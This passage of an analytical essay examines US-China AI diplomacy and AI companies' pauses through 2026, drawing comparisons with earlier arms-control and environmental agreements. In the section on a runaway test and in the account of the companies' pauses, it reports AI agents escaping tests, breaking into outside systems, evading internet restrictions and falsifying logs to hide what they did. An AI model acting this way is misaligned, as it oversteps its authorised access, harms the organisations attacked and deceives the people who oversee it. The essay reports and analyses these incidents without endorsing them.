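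Sears's explanation is also hard to test. He defined failure as a response too weak to remove the danger, and great powers that respond strongly will nearly always have described the danger as serious. To avoid circular reasoning, one would have to identify which description of the danger had prevailed before knowing the outcome. Baruch's case shows how difficult that is. Lewis Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, quotes Baruch's opening words to the UN commission: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." Someone listening in June 1946 could have concluded that the appeal to humanity had prevailed, even as the American government was losing hope in the plan behind it.

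### When a common danger led to agreement

Conduct could change the danger in all of these cases, so that condition does not separate the successes from the failures. The other three vary more:

| Case | Was the danger shared? | Gain from defecting | Could others see it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of atomic energy | Unequally | Very large | Only with inspectors | No agreement |
| Hotline | Yes | None | Yes | Lasting link |
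| Partial test ban | Yes | Small, as underground tests continued | Yes | Treaty held, arms race went on |
| Biological weapons | Partly | Large in Soviet eyes | No | Soviet Union cheated |
| Smallpox | Yes | None | Mostly | Eradication |
| Ozone | Yes | Small, given substitutes and trade rules | Mostly | CFCs phased out |
| Climate change | Yes, but unequally | Large | Mostly | Weak treaties |
| Covid-19 | Yes | Large while vaccine was scarce | Partly | Little cooperation |

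Greater dangers did not reliably produce more cooperation. Nuclear war would have been far worse than a thinner ozone layer, but governments did much more about the ozone layer. Agreements held where governments had little to gain by defecting, as the models would predict. In two of the four successes, negotiators had helped to keep that gain small by leaving underground tests out of one treaty and adding trade rules to the other. Leaving an activity out is easier than adding trade rules, but it can leave the most dangerous competition unrestricted.

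Being able to detect cheating helped, but the climate case shows that it was not enough. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification has worked in the past when outsiders could tell the forbidden activity from civilian work and when the technology was not built into the economy. They expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. The test ban met both, and the Biological Weapons Convention failed the first. CFCs were in millions of refrigerators but were still phased out, so the second condition matters less if substitutes exist. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that, unlike nuclear technology in the 1940s, AI is developed by private companies and already widely used by businesses. A superintelligence project might be easy to recognise if it needed its own enormous data centres, but not if it grew out of a company's ordinary products.

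Anyone who picks cases by hand can produce a pattern like the one in the table. Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers, so eight cases could not separate the effects of the three factors even if each combination occurred once. The United States and the Soviet Union were also the main rivals in five of the eight cases. Other writers could choose different cases. Barrett's slides include a 1911 treaty that saved the North Pacific fur seal by banning hunting at sea and sharing out the catch, while a pessimist could add the World Disarmament Conference of the 1930s, which collapsed. Even the Montreal Protocol, the great success, may be a poor guide, since DeSombre, in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls it "remarkably particular".

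Hindsight affects the answers too. The gain from atmospheric tests looks small now, but in 1963 American generals worried that the Soviet Union had learned more than the United States had from testing very large bombs. If the treaty had collapsed, historians would probably call that gain large.

Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that their study covers a single case and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. They recommend looking instead at how leaders formed their beliefs and plans. By the middle of 1946, for instance, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of international control, yet the talks continued for months. A government's participation in talks is therefore weak evidence that it expects, or even wants, an agreement.

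## What governments and AI companies have done about AI since 2023

The American and Chinese governments and most of the leading AI companies have said since 2023 that advanced AI could do great harm. What they have done is better evidence of how they weigh that danger. Signing a declaration is weak evidence, because a government that intends to race can do it as easily as one that intends to hold back. Withholding a valuable product or stopping a training run is stronger evidence, because it requires a sacrifice. The strongest would be an agreement whose parties can check on each other, as the parties to the 1963 test ban could, but that is also the hardest to reach.

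### Declarations and chip controls, 2023 to 2025

On 1 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed that many of the risks call for international cooperation. This is the common-threat argument, but the declaration is not binding. Two weeks earlier, the United States had tightened the export controls that keep advanced AI chips out of China.

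A government that believes AI is dangerous can still support such controls, since Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead for safety work requires having a lead. But the controls slow only the rival, so they count as restraint only if the leader later uses the extra time for safety.

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, while the Americans sent national security officials and wanted to discuss specific risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

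The Trump administration at first moved away from international coordination. In February 2025 it refused to sign the declaration from the Paris AI summit, which China signed. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, opens by saying the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan called for fewer regulations, more exports of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of the chip controls. It also recommended testing advanced models for national security risks and exploring chips that can report their location. These chips were meant to catch smugglers, but inspectors could use similar devices to check compliance with a treaty.

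Three days later, China published its own plan for the global governance of AI and proposed a new international organisation to carry it out. The plan suggested that China was willing to cooperate, but it required little of China, and a new organisation would also have given Beijing more influence over the rules.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Each government gave its own account of what they had agreed about AI:

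| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors | A dialogue between the two governments on AI |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on "super intelligence", the next exchange "by November", and a channel for incidents | A dialogue on AI, the next exchange "in November", and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions | Xi's call for more communication on safety risks and for lasting human control |

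In May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman formally announced that the leaders had agreed to hold the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), and spoke broadly of developing and governing AI. Washington published no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The "protocol" came from remarks by the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The two versions overlap on misuse. SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs. Neither government has to slow its own AI development to keep models away from these groups.

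The September statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are almost word for word the same. One difference is that the White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "AI" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or "SI", while the Chinese text kept "AI". The disagreement is trivial, but it is odd because the White House listed the new name among the points agreed.

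After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) had no details on what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, but it records no agreement on guardrails or military AI.

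Even if both governments accept Bessent's version, neither gives up much by promising that no machine will start a war on its behalf, because neither wants that to happen. The promise would also be hard to check, because outsiders cannot see how a military reaches its decisions. An officer who spends ten seconds approving a machine's list of targets is "involved" in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless the limits were clear. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the American defence secretary had announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

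#### The exchange due in November

Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round of the new dialogue in September. The two sides set the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. A Caixin column published three days before that date, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), referred to the round as upcoming. It is unconfirmed whether the meeting took place or what it produced.

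The two sides had modest expectations. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that they expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The Caixin column proposes that they also discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If both countries imposed the same duties, a company in either one could take precautions without fearing that its foreign competitors would skip them, an assurance that exchanging best practices does not give.

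Both rounds were part of the two countries' trade negotiations, unlike the 2024 talks. This means senior leaders take part and meetings are regular, but a dispute over tariffs or minerals could interrupt the dialogue. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### What counts as an incident

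The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on, and is meant to let each quickly warn the other when one of its AI systems does something dangerous. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, gives the example of AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in the other country. That country might mistake this for a deliberate attack, as Xiao warned.

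In mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A Chinese commentary account explained in Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the negotiators had run short of time in September and left such details for November. It listed what they still had to settle:

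- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
- which incidents a government must report, and how soon
- what information it must share
- what happens if it fails to report

Each government also has to find out about an incident before it can report one. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo points out that both would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents.

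The channel resembles the 1963 hotline, which neither superpower could gain by refusing. But an AI incident report discloses more than a hotline call. A government that admits its AI agents have escaped also reveals what they can do and how its safeguards failed, which a rival could exploit. It may therefore prefer not to report accidents it thinks the other side will never notice. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

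The United States and China may also disagree about who decides which AI risks are serious. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whom AI Safety China quotes, wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept risk-assessment rules that the United States had defined alone.

A near miss at sea may be one reason for the channel. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report of 18 September that American military analysts had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship that spring. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, and forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The commentary links the incident to the channel because negotiators met two days after CNN's report. Neither government has confirmed the link, and they had already agreed in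 May to talk about AI. If CNN's story is right, an incident channel would not have helped much, because the Americans were unaware of the mistake until the analyst noticed it.

### The race alongside the talks

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. China threatened countermeasures.

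The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent's department was preparing to cooperate with China on AI and restricting China's computing power in the same month. He sees no contradiction between the two policies. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he thinks American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

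Bessent describes AI as a threat to both countries when he discusses the dialogue and as a threat from China when he discusses chips. Sears found the same choice between two descriptions of a danger in earlier cases. So far, describing AI as a shared threat has led to meetings rather than the binding rules that have come from describing it as a threat from China.

China has also continued to compete. Before the Beijing summit, a White House memo accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal advanced American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Huxiu mentions another American accusation, made in September, that six Chinese companies had copied American models by using their answers to train new ones. China took part in the talks anyway. Chip controls were not on the agenda, which probably helped keep the talks going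 but left out the part of the race that matters most to both sides.

American policy has not been consistently hawkish either. Washington has let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, a powerful but older design, under licence. Trump defended such sales by saying that China would otherwise make its own chips. A government that fully believed the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world would probably not sell its only serious rival the chips to build it. The sales suggest that the administration values winning less than it claims in speeches, or that it values Nvidia's revenue more.

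### A withheld model and a runaway test

Two events in the summer of 2026 supposedly changed minds about the danger of AI. In the first, the Trump administration kept two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, off the market while it assessed them. Fable stayed unavailable for weeks. It is a version of Anthropic's more dangerous Mythos model, with added guardrails that make it refuse some requests. Officials worried about what malicious people could do with it.

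The hold cost both companies sales, so it was more than talk. But it delayed the release of finished models without requiring the companies to stop developing the next ones. It was also partly a measure against foreign rivals, since withholding a model keeps Chinese hackers from using it.

Jeremie Harris, an analyst with a hawkish reputation on China, is certain that China and other adversaries will find ways around the guardrails of any model like Fable once it is released, according to NonZero Newsletter. He therefore thinks the government was right to hold Fable back, and perhaps should have done so for longer. But he thinks routine delays would harm the whole American industry. He sees a choice between a treaty, which he calls "very hard" to verify, and disrupting China's AI by "sub-threshold warfare", meaning hostile acts short of open war.

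Harris reasons like a player in a stag hunt. The hold on Fable made his case more urgent because it showed what a country would lose by being cautious alone. He is only one analyst, though, and the government has not adopted his view. NonZero Newsletter says more people in the foreign policy establishment now stress the downsides of a breakneck race, but Harris is the only convert it describes.

The second event came in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government health data portal.

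The attack cannot explain Harris's change of mind, because he spoke before Hugging Face disclosed it, or the decision to hold a dialogue, which was made in May. It may well have influenced the incident channel, since Triolo considers an agent gaining unauthorised access to foreign websites a likely trigger. The attack's clearest effect was on the companies.

### The companies' pauses

Between July and September 2026, three American companies held something back:

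| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of training | The training for several weeks |
| Meta | The release of a Muse model | A delay |
| OpenAI | Most work with its most capable models that involved using tools | Until it had more safeguards |
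| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, and Anthropic described its own measures in a post on 31 August. OpenAI paused a second time after a new escape in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training had got around internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

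Some of these pauses must have been expensive, but all were unilateral. No company made its pause depend on what a competitor did, and competitors carried on. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, days after OpenAI had stopped most work on its best models. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after its largest training run resumed.

The pauses are also weaker evidence for the common-threat argument than they seem. Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A company whose models do this faces lawsuits, official investigations and nervous customers, whatever its rivals do. In the build-or-pause model, a danger that falls only on the builder deters it more than a danger everyone shares. The companies may have paused mainly to limit the harm to themselves. If so, the pauses are little evidence of how they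 would respond to a catastrophe that would ruin their competitors too.

A competitor could still learn something from them. Suppose it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a company is willing to put safety ahead of speed. The figures below are invented:

| What the company does | Chance if it is willing | Chance if it is not | Competitor's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses restraint | 90% | 90% | 40% |
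| Pauses for two weeks after an accident | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Shelves its flagship product | 60% | 10% | 80% |

An endorsement doesn't change the estimate, because both kinds of company would give one. A short pause after a public embarrassment changes it a little. Giving up a major product changes it a lot, unless the product was too unreliable to sell.

Anthropic had already made its restraint more dependent on its rivals. Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. This is a retreat from unilateral restraint, but also what one would expect from a company that thinks pausing alone would only let a less careful developer get ahead.

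### From pausing to pacing

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A letter in July had used a similar title, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on how fast to advance, and that governments cooperate around the world. Anthropic committed only to the first of these steps.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to accept embedded evaluators too, according to the news agency ANI. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down as a whole, and cited Meta's delay of its Muse model. In effect, he argued that each company can look after its own safety.

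Altman's reply is the closest the companies have come to reciprocity, since one company's promise prompted a direct competitor to match it. But they promised to let outsiders watch, which does not stop a company from racing. Fudenberg and Koh's model implies that the evaluators would help with pacing only if competitors learned what they found. Nobody committed to the second step, which would limit speed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay appeared. That does not contradict the essay, because pacing allows progress, but without an agreed pace nobody can tell whether a given release was too fast.

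On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It gives the companies similar procedures, which might help if they ever agree on limits. Controls and audits do not themselves slow AI development, and no Chinese company signed.

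#### Whom a slowdown protects

Critics have long suspected that the leading companies want rules that would hold back smaller competitors. In 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team Google Brain, accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to shape regulation in its favour.

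The charge is strongest against rules that cost every company the same amount. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends a thousandth of its revenue on them, while one with revenue of $20 million spends all of it. A rule that applied only to the most powerful models would avoid this. A limit on how fast companies could advance the frontier might even help smaller companies, since they could catch up while the leaders waited.

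A slowdown could also benefit the leading companies as a cartel would, by letting them all spend less on competing with each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if each firm lost more from its rival's progress than it gained from its own, firms would prefer to slow down together even without any danger. Fudenberg and Koh rule out this case by assumption. Competition authorities would have reason to ask whether an agreement to slow down was protecting the public or the companies' profits.

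The companies' behaviour does not fit the charge neatly. Neither Musk's company nor Meta had the leading model in September, but Musk endorsed Amodei's essay while Zuckerberg saw no need for a general slowdown. OpenAI's long pause hurt OpenAI and helped its competitors. A company may also profit from a rule that is needed anyway, so its motives don't show how dangerous AI is, though they are a good reason to let someone else write the rule.

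### Brakes and guardrails

Trump has been the most important opponent of a slowdown. The day after the White House announced the dialogue with China, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". VOA reports that in Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of a technology he called "almost completely good".

His tone had changed by the end of that trip, when he told reporters that super intelligence (SI) "may be too super" and announced the joint guardrails, which KJZZ describes as a new move for him. According to Frudd, he also said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Yet he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

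These statements are consistent if Trump objects to international bodies but not to a deal between two leaders, and if the guardrails are light enough not to slow the race. He may also have changed his position for domestic reasons. KJZZ reports that he was under pressure from a growing number of technology outages, and that voters from both parties had opposed the unchecked growth of data centres in the midterm elections. If he accepts guardrails to calm voters, he may lose interest in them once voters are no longer concerned.

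Some specialists think the rivalry leaves little room for more cooperation. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But he also thinks Trump can approve talks more easily because he is confident in the American lead. If so, the talks could become harder to sustain as China closes the gap.

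Other Americans want to go much further. According to VOA, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in November doubting that people could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than themselves. VOA also reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Wang's warning is notable because he is a senior figure at a company building such systems, but so far it is only a warning.

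### How much of each

| Act | What it amounts to | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, AI dialogue, "joint guardrails" | Talk | Nobody |
| Human involvement in military decisions | An unwritten understanding, on the American account | Both governments, with no means of checking |
| Incident channel | An agreement with its terms unsettled | Both governments, once they define an incident |
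| Hold on Fable and GPT-5.6 | Costly restraint on release | Two American companies, for a time |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Costly restraint on development | Each company, by its own choice |
| Embedded evaluators | A promise that one competitor matched | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| White House accord | A joint promise | Six American companies, with no legal force |
| Chip controls | Rivalry backed by law | Sellers of advanced chips |

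Most of what the two governments have done together is talk. Some restraint has required sacrifice, but it was brief, came only from the American side, and mostly followed an accident or a specific fear about one model. None of these acts is a verified agreement to limit AI development, whether between the two countries or between competing companies.

The restraint has also come from actors who could stop on their own. OpenAI can halt its training in a day, and an American president can hold back an American model. Such pauses can happen quickly, and tend to be short, because neither actor needs to trust a rival to make them. Of the items in the table, only the incident channel and the embedded evaluators could give a rival new information about what the other side is doing. In November, the channel still had no published definition of an incident.
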